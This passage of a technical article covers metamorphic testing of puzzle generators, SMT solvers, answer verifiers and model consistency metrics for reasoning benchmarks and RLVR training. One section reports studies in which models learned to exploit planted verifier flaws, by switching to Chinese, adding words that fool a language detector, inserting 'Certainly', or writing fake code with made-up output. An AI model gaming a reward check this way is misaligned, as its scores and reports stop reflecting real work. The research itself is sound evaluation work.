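A shrinking program that only deletes edges would stop at the three-node graph, because deleting either edge makes node 2 truly unreachable. If the program can also choose a new question and a new relabelling, it can shrink the failing case to a single edge. With the edge 1–2, the solver finds a distance of 1 from node 1 to node 2, but when the two labels are swapped, it reports that there is no path. A programmer will probably find the mistake within minutes of seeing this case.

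### A fault that no relabelling reveals

Another solver finds the right path but counts its nodes instead of its edges. For the same three-node path, it returns 3 instead of 2 under all six labellings. Its error on any other graph is also unchanged by relabelling, so comparing relabelled pairs cannot reveal the fault.

Splitting the path at its middle node reveals the fault. Each half has two nodes, so the solver returns 2 and 2, which add up to 4 instead of 3. This happens for every path with a middle node, because the solver counts that node in both halves.

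Splitting also misses some faults. As noted in the first section, a solver that returns double the true length passes this check on every graph. If all edges have length 1, another relation catches this fault. When a new node is attached to the goal by a single edge, the distance to the new node must be 1 more than the distance to the goal, but the doubling solver's answer increases by 2.

| Fault in the solver | Relabel the nodes | Split the path | Extend the path by one node |
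|---|---|---|---|
| Stores edges one way | Sometimes revealed | Never | Never, if the new node gets the highest label |
| Counts nodes, not edges | Never | Always | Never |
| Doubles the length | Never | Never | Always |

Testing more instances helps only where the table entry is "sometimes". A single path is enough to reveal either of the other two faults if the tester uses the right relation, but no number of instances will reveal them otherwise.

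### How far a few relations can replace an answer key

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how close a set of relations comes to an answer key. They used five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, for tasks such as packing several knapsacks and multiplying sparse matrices. Students new to the method received three hours of training, then ninety minutes per program to write as many relations as they could. The trainers discarded eleven invalid relations and kept 99.

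These relations revealed three real faults in two of the programs before the main experiment began. In the matrix program, one line set entry 0 of an array instead of entry 1, and 17 of that program's 22 relations revealed the fault. Both programs came from published work, so a reference solver copied from a book may still be wrong.

Liu and colleagues fixed the three faults and then generated 4,733 damaged versions of the five programs, each with one small change to the code. They compared metamorphic testing with two kinds of random testing. Without an answer key, random testing notices a fault only when the program crashes. With a key, for which the undamaged program served, it also notices wrong outputs. Every method could use up to 1,000 inputs. If C is the number of faults found by crashes alone, K the number found with the key and M the number found with metamorphic relations, the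 score is

(M − C) / (K − C).

A score of 0 means that the relations reveal no faults beyond those revealed by crashes, and a score of 1 means that they reveal as many faults as the key. When all of a program's relations were used, the scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.18. Scores can exceed 1 because the follow-up instances include inputs that were not in the random tests.

Much smaller sets did nearly as well. To reach a score of 0.9, the five programs needed 5, 4, 4, 3 and 6 relations on average. The figure of three to six relations in Chen and colleagues' review seems to come from this experiment. A score of 0.9 means that the relations closed 90 percent of the gap between the two kinds of random testing, not that they found 90 percent of all the faults. The relations were also picked arbitrarily from the students' lists, although both the review and the original paper's conclusion call them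 diverse.

Single relations varied enormously. Of the 99, 19 reached 0.9 on their own, while 14 scored below 0.1.

Liu and colleagues tested diversity separately. Four people experienced in metamorphic testing grouped each program's relations by how similar they seemed. The researchers then compared sets containing at most one relation from each group with random sets of the same size. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, the diverse sets both found significantly more faults and gave significantly steadier results. With the four assessors' groupings pooled, the diverse sets gave steadier results in all five programs but found significantly more faults in only three.

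So diversity seems to protect against an unlucky choice of relations more reliably than it raises the average. That protection is still useful because a task's author normally chooses one set and keeps it. The programs were small and the faults artificial, but reference solvers for puzzles and graph questions are often small algorithmic programs too.

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, propose a rule for deciding when a program has been tested enough. The source instances must meet some ordinary standard of coverage, such as together running every line of code. Each source instance must also go through at least k relations that expect different kinds of relationship between the outputs. Relabelling a graph and swapping the ends of a path would count as one kind, because both expect equal lengths, while splitting the path would count as another, because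 it expects a sum. In experiments on seven programs, sets of tests that came closer to meeting the rule usually found more faults.

### Faults in logic solvers

Researchers have tested much larger programs in similar ways, especially SMT solvers. Two of the most widely used are Z3, with over 436,000 lines of code, and CVC4, with over 238,000. Their most troublesome error is a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable", because it comes with no assignment that the user could check by substitution.

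Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, build a new formula out of two old ones that have the same known answer. Take two satisfiable formulas:

x > 0 ∧ x > 1 and y < 0 ∧ y < 1.

Introduce a new variable z, intended to equal x + y. Then x can also be written as z − y, and y as z − x. Join the two formulas with "and", and replace some occurrences of x and y, chosen at random, with these expressions:

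(x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1) ∧ (z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1).

Any pair of solutions to the two old formulas also solves the new one when z = x + y. For example, x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1 satisfy all four conditions, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

To combine two unsatisfiable formulas, the method joins them with "or" and adds the equation z = x + y as a further condition. Without the equation, the result could be satisfiable. For example, replacing the second x in x > 0 ∧ x < 0 with z − y gives x > 0 ∧ z − y < 0, which is true for x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. The equation forces z − y to equal x, which restores the contradiction.

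Winterer and colleagues started from 75,097 formulas, whose answers they obtained from Z3 and cross-checked with CVC4. Over four months in 2019, their tool generated about 800 million fused formulas. The developers confirmed 45 bugs, 37 in Z3 and 8 in CVC4, and 29 of the 45 were wrong answers rather than crashes or slow runs. Eight of the wrong-answer bugs in Z3 were present in a version released three years earlier. The substitution step mattered, since only 5 of 50 reported bugs reappeared when the researchers joined the original formulas without substitution.

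One of the fused formulas was unsatisfiable, but both Z3 and CVC4 reported it as satisfiable, so comparing the two solvers alone would not have revealed the error. Checking a dataset with a second solver can miss errors in the same way, particularly since different programmers can overlook the same special case.

STORM, a tool that Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues presented in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), takes a formula apart instead. It gives every variable a value and works out which parts of the formula are true under those values. It then builds larger formulas from the parts with "and" and "not", keeping track of whether each is true. Finally, it combines the true formulas and the negations of the false ones into a new problem. The chosen values satisfy the new problem, so the correct answer must be "satisfiable", whatever the answer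 to the original formula was. The tester needs only one run of the solver because this answer is known in advance. However, STORM can't reveal a solver that wrongly answers "satisfiable".

Mansur and colleagues tested seven solvers and found 29 bugs that produced a wrong "unsatisfiable": 23 in Z3 and its experimental variants, 4 in Yices2 and 2 in MathSAT5. One bug appeared when a simplification step in Z3 received

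¬B ∧ ¬(¬A ∧ B) ∧ A,

which is true when A is true and B is false. The shorter formula ¬B ∧ A has exactly the same meaning but didn't trigger the bug.

Shrinking a failing test is harder for STORM than for a relation between two runs. If a deletion or simplification makes the formula truly unsatisfiable, the solver's "unsatisfiable" becomes correct and no longer reveals the bug. STORM avoids this by generating new formulas from the failing one under tighter size limits, since every formula it generates is satisfiable. This reduced size by a median of 86.1 percent. A general-purpose shrinking program, with a corrected solver to supply the true answers, produced a result for only 4 of 19 bugs, but those results were much smaller, for example 272 bytes instead of 11,687.

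Later tools found more bugs, partly by giving up the guarantee that the correct answer to each test formula is known. OpFuzz, from Winterer, Zhang and Su's *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020), swaps one operator for another that takes the same kind of input, such as > for =. The swap may change the answer in an unknown way, so the tool compares Z3 with CVC4 and reports disagreements. In a year it led to 819 confirmed bugs, 184 of them wrong answers. Yao, Huang and colleagues report 518 confirmed bugs in the same two solvers after six months in *Fuzzing SMT Solvers via Two-Dimensional Input* (2021). *Once4All* (2025) uses language models to write the programs that generate test formulas.

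These totals can't be used to rank the methods because the campaigns differed in length and in the solver versions and settings they covered. The documentation of the fusion tool, yinyang's *Fusion*, recommends OpFuzz to testers who have several suitable solvers and fusion to those with only one. Someone writing a new reasoning task usually has only one solver, written for that task.

Metamorphic testing can also check running time. Abbasi and Darulova (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers*, simplify floating-point formulas without changing their meaning, such as by replacing u − 0 with u, and expect the solver to take no longer on the simplified version. They found slowdowns in all four solvers they tested, up to 33.4 times for Z3 and 1.8 times for Bitwuzla. Formulas from real programs revealed more slowdowns than formulas generated at random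 from a grammar.

A slower run doesn't prove that the solver is wrong, because simpler formulas aren't necessarily faster to solve. But slow runs can still distort a dataset. If a generator discards every instance on which the solver times out, it may keep one version of a problem and drop an equivalent one only because of how they are written.

### Right answers that the labels give away

Filtering can introduce a bias even when every stored answer is right. Suppose a generator draws random trees, which are connected graphs with exactly one path between any two nodes. It picks a start and a goal at random, and discards the question if the one-way solver described above finds no path. Any path the solver finds is the only one, so its length is correct. But the labels rise along the path in every question the generator keeps, so the goal always has a higher label than the start.

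The surviving questions are also much too easy. A path with d edges has d + 1 nodes, and their labels rise in only one of (d + 1)! possible orders. The filter therefore keeps one in 2 questions at distance 1, one in 6 at distance 2 and one in 24 at distance 3.

Relabelling would reveal that solver's fault, but a generator can also be biased when its solver is flawless. Take the question of whether two nodes in a ten-node graph are connected. For "yes", the generator draws a tree on all ten nodes and picks any two of them. For "no", it draws two separate trees, numbers one of them 1 to 5 and the other 6 to 10, and picks a node from each. Someone who never looks at the edges can answer "no" whenever one label is at most 5 and the other is at least 6. This is right for every "no" instance and for 4/9 of the "yes" instances, so if the two kinds are equally common, the shortcut scores 72 percent.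 (The section on graph problems describes a published dataset, Erdős, with a comparable regularity.)

The solver makes no mistakes here, so every metamorphic relation for it holds. Fresh instances don't help either, because a rule like this one also works on instances the model has never seen. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that their generators remove the concern about memorisation because no two instances are identical, but an unlimited supply of instances only gives the model more practice with the rule.

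One way to test for the problem is to train a simple classifier that sees only the labels in the question, not the edges, and measure its accuracy on new instances. If it does better than always giving the most common answer, the labels carry information about the answer. With 1,000 new instances and equally common answers, the standard error of a score from guessing is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 72 percent would be unmistakable. A one-point advantage would need about 10,000 instances to reach two standard errors. If the classifier finds nothing, the labels may still contain a more complicated pattern.

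The other test compares a language model's accuracy on the original instances with its accuracy on randomly relabelled ones. A model that relied entirely on the rule about the two halves would fall from 72 to 50 percent. Here too, the tester should sort or shuffle the edges in the same way in both versions. This test shows only whether a particular model uses the labels. A model that ignores them would score the same on both versions, even though the original instances are still biased and another model could learn the bias.

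Random relabelling during generation fixes this fault. For each instance, the generator draws a new permutation of the labels, uniformly at random and independently of everything else, and applies it to the graph, the question and any stored witness. Every pair of labels is then equally likely to appear in the question, whether the answer is yes or no, so the rule about the two halves scores exactly 50 percent. If the generator also reruns the solver after relabelling and compares the answers, every instance also tests the solver.

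A single permutation for the whole dataset wouldn't work, because the two groups of five would get the same new numbers in every instance. If the generator lists all of one tree's edges before the other's, their order may still show where the first tree ends. The generator also has to recompute the answer after relabelling if it depends on the labels, as when the task asks for the smallest-numbered node in a group.

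Relabelling also can't remove clues from the structure of the graph. A ten-node tree has nine edges, while two five-node trees have eight in total, so in this example counting the edges always gives the right answer. The generator could add an edge to one of the smaller trees to make the totals equal, but then only the "no" graphs would contain a cycle.

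## Testing verifiers with equivalent answers

Even when an instance is sound and its stored answer is right, the verifier can mark a correct response wrong or a wrong one right. Write V(x, y) for the reward that the verifier gives to answer y on instance x, where 1 is full credit and 0 is none. V should satisfy three relations:

- If y′ is the same answer as y written differently, then V(x, y′) = V(x, y).
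- If g transforms the instance and ρ(g) changes the answer to match, then V(gx, ρ(g)y) = V(x, y).
- If y is wrong, it earns 0, and it still earns 0 after the tester rewrites it or transforms it along with the instance.

A verifier that compares strings breaks the rule about rewriting as soon as the stored answer is "1/2" and the model submits "0.5".

A shortest-path problem illustrates the rule about transforming. In a graph with the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–4, both 1, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4 are shortest paths from 1 to 4. Suppose the reference solver returns 1, 2, 4 and the verifier accepts only that path. Swapping the labels 2 and 3 and sorting the edges gives the same list as before, so the solver returns 1, 2, 4 again. But the swap changes a submitted path of 1, 2, 4 to 1, 3, 4, which the verifier rejects. A tester who translates the stored path instead of rerunning the solver would miss the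 fault, because the verifier would compare 1, 3, 4 with itself.

Relabeling can also test how a verifier handles wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is node 7 and the verifier accepts any response that contains the stored answer. It correctly rejects 12. After the tester swaps the labels 7 and 2, the correct answer is 2 and 12 is still wrong, but the verifier accepts it because "12" contains a 2.

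The rule about wrong answers has to fix the reward at 0, because a verifier that accepts everything satisfies the other two rules. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited Reasoning Gym and found a verifier that accepts almost everything. The task is to decide whether a Game of Life pattern will halt. The verifier converts both the submitted and the stored answer with Python's `bool`, which turns any non-empty text into "true", including the word "False". Every non-empty response therefore earns full credit.

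The same audit found verifiers that accept only the stored answer. The `codeio` verifier never runs the program on the model's proposed input, and the verifier for the number puzzle `survo` compares the grid cell by cell with one stored solution. The fix is to check whether the answer solves the problem. *RLVE* (2025) describes a Sudoku verifier that checks the puzzle's rules for this reason.

A verifier of this kind can also reveal bad stored answers. Sileo and colleagues found that SynLogic, another collection of generated puzzles, draws the inequality signs in its futoshiki grids at random, regardless of the stored answer. With the default four signs, only 1 in 16 stored answers satisfies all of them, so a verifier that checked the signs would reject most of the stored answers.

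### An audit of four verifiers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) is an audit that applies metamorphic testing to the verifiers of mathematical answers. Hugging Face had reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94 percent of its own reference answers, and had blamed the parsing of LaTeX, the notation most mathematicians use to type formulas. Xin wanted to know which ways of writing an answer cause these failures.

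The audit covers four verifiers. Two are configurations of the math-verify library: the default, which looks for LaTeX, and one that looks only for plain expressions. The third is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, which tidies both answers and compares the text. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra with the SymPy library.

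Xin started from 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic because the public datasets contain few sets and intervals. The 43 transformations applied to these answers fall into three classes. Some preserve the meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop, so rejecting the result is an error. Others change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, so accepting the result is an error. The rest add text that some verifiers aren't meant to handle, such as a unit or the words "The answer is". Xin recorded which forms each verifier is meant to handle and did not count rejections of other forms as errors. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts in total.

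A verifier can also crash or run out of time (Xin allowed five seconds). Counting a crash as a rejection would make a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer look perfect, so the audit reports how often each verifier returned a verdict separately. The table gives the results for rewritten correct answers.

| Verifier | Accepted, of all inputs | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of those judged |
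|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The top and bottom verifiers differ by about 41 points. The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it parsed successfully, so it needs better parsing, while the other three need looser comparisons.

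Each score leaves out the forms outside that verifier's stated scope, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. Adding these forms back, using the rejection rates that Xin lists separately, lowers the string normaliser's score to about 87 percent and the plain-expression configuration's to about 42 percent. The normaliser's lead over the cascade therefore comes from the excluded forms, and the gap between best and worst grows to about 46 points. The two configurations of math-verify disagreed on 49.9 percent of the full set of pairs, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers seldom report.

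Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1 percent of the plain-expression configuration's. Both accept one half written as a LaTeX fraction but reject it when a full stop or a line break follows. These shares depend partly on the design of the test, since half of all the rewritten answers differed only in whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2 percent of those answers and 37.5 percent of the rewritten sets, which were far fewer. Still, it rejected no unreduced fractions, so difficult mathematics is not the main problem. These rates don't show how many correct answers a real model would lose, because models don't produce all these variants equally often.

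### When 10,001 counts as 10,000

The cascade also accepted wrong answers. Xin changed correct whole-number answers by 1, either up or down. The cascade rejected all the changed answers when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The other three verifiers rejected them all.

The cause is a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The cascade accepts a submitted number p for a reference r if

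|p − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|.

At r = 1,000 the permitted error is 0.1, so 1,001 fails. At r = 10,000 it is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes, and at r = 250,000 it is 25. The cascade judged 1,287 off-by-one answers and accepted the 206 where r was 10,000 or more, for an overall false acceptance rate of 16.0 percent. That rate depends entirely on the proportion of large numbers in the test.

The choice of relation matters here too. In the leg-counting question from the first section, the right answer is 42 and the verifier rejects 43. Multiplying the number of each animal by 1,000 changes these answers to 42,000 and 43,000, and the verifier still rejects the wrong one because its relative tolerance grows in proportion to the answer. Adding 2,500 cows changes them to 10,042 and 10,043, and the verifier accepts both because the tolerance has grown while the answers still differ by only 1.

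The same tolerance appears in a grader in AReaL, a training library from inclusionAI. According to the grader's opening comment, its code is largely copied from earlier projects. It still contains a separate check for whole numbers, but that check is commented out. To allow for percentages, the grader by default also accepts answers that match the reference divided or multiplied by 100, so a model that answers 4,200 legs instead of 42 gets full credit.

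A smaller tolerance only raises the size at which off-by-one answers pass. An example in NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers, uses a tolerance of 1 in a million, which still accepts them when the correct answer is 1,000,000 or more. The guide advises choosing the tolerance from the task's units and expected precision. For counts, that means comparing whole numbers exactly.

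### What each error does in training

In RLVR, the training program usually draws several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the average of the group. If the verifier rejects a fraction FNR of correct answers and accepts a fraction FPR of wrong ones, both at random, a correct answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FNR − FPR.

With FNR = 0.2 and FPR = 0.1, for example, the signal is 70% as strong as it would be without errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

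False rejections can remove the training signal altogether. If a model gives eight answers to a hard question, two of them correct, and the verifier rejects all eight, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had rejected and found that 38.5 percent of the rejected answers were correct. Early in one training run, the verifier found no correct answer for half of the questions, but only 35 percent actually had none. Xu and colleagues then had a small language model re-examine every rejection. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5 percent, mostly because of a ten-point gain on a benchmark whose answers are hard to verify. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often the small model accepts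 wrong answers.

The errors that metamorphic relations reveal are usually not random, and a model can learn to avoid or trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in the verifier for a Reasoning Gym task that involves adding and subtracting decimal numbers. In one run, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. The table shows accuracy on new questions after training with other errors.

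| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack a certain LaTeX marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

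False acceptance did far more damage, but the extent depended on what the models had to do to trigger it. With "Certainly", they put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, and they could learn nothing more from the reward once every response got full credit. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, so training rewarded a habit that produces wrong answers.

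Egashira and colleagues also tested a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the same as in Xin's cascade, on a model that already followed instructions. This tolerance accepts 79.640 when the correct answer is 79.637. Accuracy stayed flat during training, and it fell with larger tolerances. In another experiment, they accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned credit but gave worse results than accepting both sides, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low. The verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will harm training.

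Some false acceptances do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which incomplete tests for computer programs inflated the training reward but left accuracy on held-out problems about the same. Xin ran no training, so it is unknown whether accepting off-by-one answers above 10,000 would mislead a model. This seems most likely in tasks with large totals, where a model can get close by estimating.

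Loosening a verifier to accept correct answers it would otherwise reject is risky. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language models used as verifiers are more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier for the model being trained to exploit. It recommends using rules where they are precise and complete, and combining rules with a language model elsewhere.

### When a strict format is part of the task

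A verifier is sometimes right to reject an equivalent answer. The training library XTuner has a school mathematics verifier with two modes. The strict mode requires the answer after four hash signs, which also tests the model's formatting, according to a comment in the code. The flexible mode takes the last number in the response. If the prompt asks for the hash signs, a response without them has failed part of the task, and the strict mode correctly gives it no credit. The same goes for a task that asks for a valid JSON file, since another program may have to read it.

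Some tasks require an answer in a particular form, so an answer can be mathematically equal to the correct one and still be wrong. If the task is to reduce 12/36 to lowest terms, the answer is 1/3, but a verifier that accepts any equal fraction also rewards a model for copying 12/36 from the question. The tester therefore has to consider what the task asks when deciding which answers count as equivalent.

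Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated awkward answers to test verifiers before training. Math-verify accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, which is an error only if the task requires a marked answer. A stricter verifier based on SymPy rejected all ten, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 test responses, compared with 90 for math-verify.

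A format requirement that the prompt doesn't state is harder to defend. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such requirements "unjustified checks" in *VerifierBench*, for which they had 19 language models write verifiers for 222 tasks. One verifier accepted currencies only as standard codes, although the task allowed other forms. Averaged over the tasks, each model's verifiers accepted between 21 and 70 percent of the correct solutions and rejected between 79 and 96 percent of the wrong ones. In the records analysed for nine of the models, at least 87.9 percent of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution they were given. Testing each verifier on one known correct solution would therefore have exposed the faults behind most of the false rejections. The models tested their own verifiers, but some never got a correct solution to pass, and others tried only solutions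 that happened to meet the unjustified check.

Even a stated format can cause errors if the stored answers don't follow it. Sileo and colleagues found that Reasoning Gym's task on powers asks for scientific notation but stores its answers as ordinary decimals. A verifier that enforced the requested format would reject the stored answer, and one that compared strings would reject a correct answer in scientific notation. NVIDIA's guide recommends recording whether the verifier found an answer separately from whether that answer matched, so that testers can distinguish formatting failures from reasoning mistakes.

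## Measuring a model's consistency

Once the generator, solver and verifier work, the tester can evaluate the policy, the language model that answers the questions. The tester must summarize the model's answers to many source instances and their follow-up instances in a few numbers, and each of the usual numbers omits some information.

### Five ways to score the same answers

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, first in the original form and then in an equivalent one. Both models get 80 right each time.

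| Result on the pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 80 | 64 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong both times | 20 | 4 |

- The change in mean accuracy is the accuracy on the follow-up instances minus the accuracy on the source instances. It is zero for both models, although Model B changed its answer to 32 questions.
- The violation rate is the share of pairs whose answers break the relation, here 0 percent for Model A and 32 percent for Model B. Computing it takes no answer key, but a model that says "yes" to everything also has a violation rate of 0.
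- Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with two right answers, here 80 and 64 percent. A model that reliably solves the same 64 questions and fails the rest would also get 64 percent, so a low score may come from instability or simply from lack of ability.
- Accuracy on all K versions extends pair accuracy to K versions of each instance. Adding versions can only lower it, so results from studies with different K aren't comparable.
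- The consistent-but-wrong share counts the pairs with the same wrong answer twice, here 20 and 4 percent. Finding these errors requires an answer key, because they cause no violations.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also report the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one version. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the model's knowledge, and the share it gets right in every version as its reliable knowledge. But the gap between the two grows with the number of versions, and on yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses needs only a few versions to get almost every question right at least once.

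In a test of 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 5 points, while up to 23 percent of questions received a different label. Some of these label changes did not involve a right answer. On a set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's label for the original wording differed from its most common label across versions for 21.8 percent of questions. It answered only 9.1 percent correctly in the original wording and 6.8 percent when scored by its most common label, so at most 15.9 percent can have gained or lost a right answer. The other label changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which count as different labels.

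### Gains and losses that cancel

Let r be the share of pairs that go from right to wrong, u the share that go from wrong to right, and q the share with two different wrong answers. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) states the two identities that matter here:

change in accuracy = u − r

violation rate = r + u + q

Losses and gains cancel in the accuracy but add up in the violation rate.

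In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference can be by reordering the answer options of 1,700 multiple-choice questions on graduate-level knowledge and law. A model's answer is unchanged if it picks the same option in its new position. They tested ordinary language models, Jev (a TypeSafe model that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text), and twelve imitations of Jev. The table shows how reversing the order of the options affected three of the models.

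| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Net gain | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 56 | 62 | 52 | 6 | 10% |
| Jev 1.14 | 113 | 120 | 176 | 7 | 24% |
| AutoTrust-JEV-9B (an imitation) | 167 | 170 | 377 | 3 | 42% |

All three models gained less than half a percentage point of accuracy. From the scores alone, the order of the options would seem to hardly affect any of them.

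The same thing happens when the questions stay fixed and the model changes slightly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed model that had the same accuracy as the original on 198 questions. Compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, or 17.17 percent of the questions each way. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, compares only these two counts, so it correctly finds no evidence of a net change, but it can't show that the answers stayed the same. The case is extreme, and equal counts are more likely to occur by chance in such a small set.

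Damage to a model can repair as many answers as it breaks. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, explain this by the margin between the probabilities a model gives its two leading options. The margin tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. When they stored the weights of Llama2-70b in 4 bits, 5.0 percent of its right answers on one benchmark changed, compared with 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. The changed wrong answers also became right somewhat more often than expected by chance.

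### What a violation rate says about errors

Since every violation involves at least one error, the violation rate gives a lower bound on the error rate for tasks with a single right answer. For one pair, let V be 1 if the answers break the relation and 0 otherwise. Let E₀ be 1 if the source answer is wrong, and E₁ be 1 if the follow-up answer is wrong. Then

V ≤ E₀ + E₁.

Averaging over all pairs turns V into the violation rate v, and E₀ and E₁ into the error rates e₀ and e₁ on the two sets of instances. Dividing by 2 gives

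(e₀ + e₁)/2 ≥ v/2.

Model B's violation rate of 32 percent implies an average error rate of at least 16 percent, and its actual error rate is 20 percent. GPT-6.1-sol's violation rate of 10 percent implies an average error rate of at least 5 percent.

The violation rate gives no upper limit on errors. Model A has no violations and the same error rate as Model B. If s is the consistent-but-wrong share, counting the errors in each kind of pair gives

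average error rate = v/2 + q/2 + s.

On yes-or-no questions q is zero, because two wrong answers are always the same, so s is exactly what the bound leaves out.

The bound gets weaker if the tester counts an instance as unstable whenever any of its K versions gets a different answer, because such an instance may contain only one error among K answers. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, state that for multiple-choice questions, the share of unstable questions is at most K times the average error rate. With ten versions, a model that is unstable on half of the questions may have an error rate of only 5 percent. Half the average violation rate over all pairs of versions gives a bound that is at least as strong.

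If a question has several right answers, such as equally short paths, the bound applies only to violations that no two right answers could produce.

A model's violation rate can fall without its accuracy rising. Ok and colleagues tested a method that presents each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, then picks the option whose two probabilities have the largest product. It made about a third of the unstable questions stable, partly by producing the same wrong answer in both orders. They also found that instability fell steeply as accuracy rose across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.95. A model with fewer violations than another may simply be better at the task, so testers should report accuracy alongside the violation rate.

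### How often answers disagree by chance

Model B may not be sensitive to the rewriting at all. Its results are exactly what one would expect from a model that answers every question correctly with probability 0.8, independently on each run. Two runs disagree if one is right and the other is wrong, which can happen in two ways, so the probability is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

For p = 0.8 this is 0.32. The tester would get a violation rate of about 32 percent by asking the same question twice.

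The effect grows with more versions. At p = 0.9, the probability that ten answers are all right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A model with 90 percent accuracy could therefore get all ten versions right on only 35 percent of problems even if the transformations had no effect. The same problem arises when counting how often a model starts with a right answer but gets a later version wrong. At p = 0.8, a model that gets the first version right will get at least one of the next seven wrong 79 percent of the time.

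The tester can't calculate this baseline from the average accuracy. Model A also averages 0.8, but its success probability could be 1 on 80 questions and 0 on the other 20, and then two runs would never disagree. Real models are usually in between, so the tester has to measure the baseline by running the same prompts again.

The follow-up instances need repeated runs too. Suppose a model solves a yes-or-no source instance with probability p and its follow-up with probability p′. Let d₀₁ be the probability that a source run and a follow-up run disagree, d₀₀ the same for two source runs, and d₁₁ the same for two follow-up runs. If the runs are independent, a few lines of algebra give

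d₀₁ − (d₀₀ + d₁₁)/2 = (p − p′)².

The excess disagreement is the square of the change in the success probability. For example, suppose a transformation lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 on half of the instances and raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 on the other half. Mean accuracy stays at 0.7, so it does not show the change. However, a source run and a follow-up run disagree 50 percent of the time, while two runs of the same instance disagree 34 percent of the time on average. The change appears as an excess of 0.16, which is 0.4².

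### Three controls

Song and colleagues had every model answer each question eight times with the options in their original order and once in each of eight different orders (the original, its reversal and six random ones). The equal number of runs matters because every additional run is another chance to fail. With the order unchanged, the twelve imitations of Jev gave the same answer all eight times on 91.9 to 100 percent of questions. When the order varied, they gave at least one wrong answer on 23.2 to 64.2 percent of the questions they had initially answered correctly. Random variation between identical requests can't account for losses of that size.

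Their design also includes a second control, which is to apply several random transformations to each instance. A single transformation may miss a fault, as when the one-way path solver from an earlier section receives one of the few labellings it can handle. And if the tester renames Bob to Carlos in every puzzle, the experiment measures the effect of the name Carlos as much as the effect of renaming. Jev 1.13 got 845 of the 1,700 questions wrong in the original order and 1,076 wrong at least once in the eight orders, and new failures kept appearing through the last order.

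The third control concerns the margin of error. Ten versions of 100 problems produce 1,000 answers, but these contain less information than answers to 1,000 unrelated problems, because a hard problem tends to be hard in every version. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. According to a formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), clustering multiplies the variance by

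1 + (m − 1)ρ,

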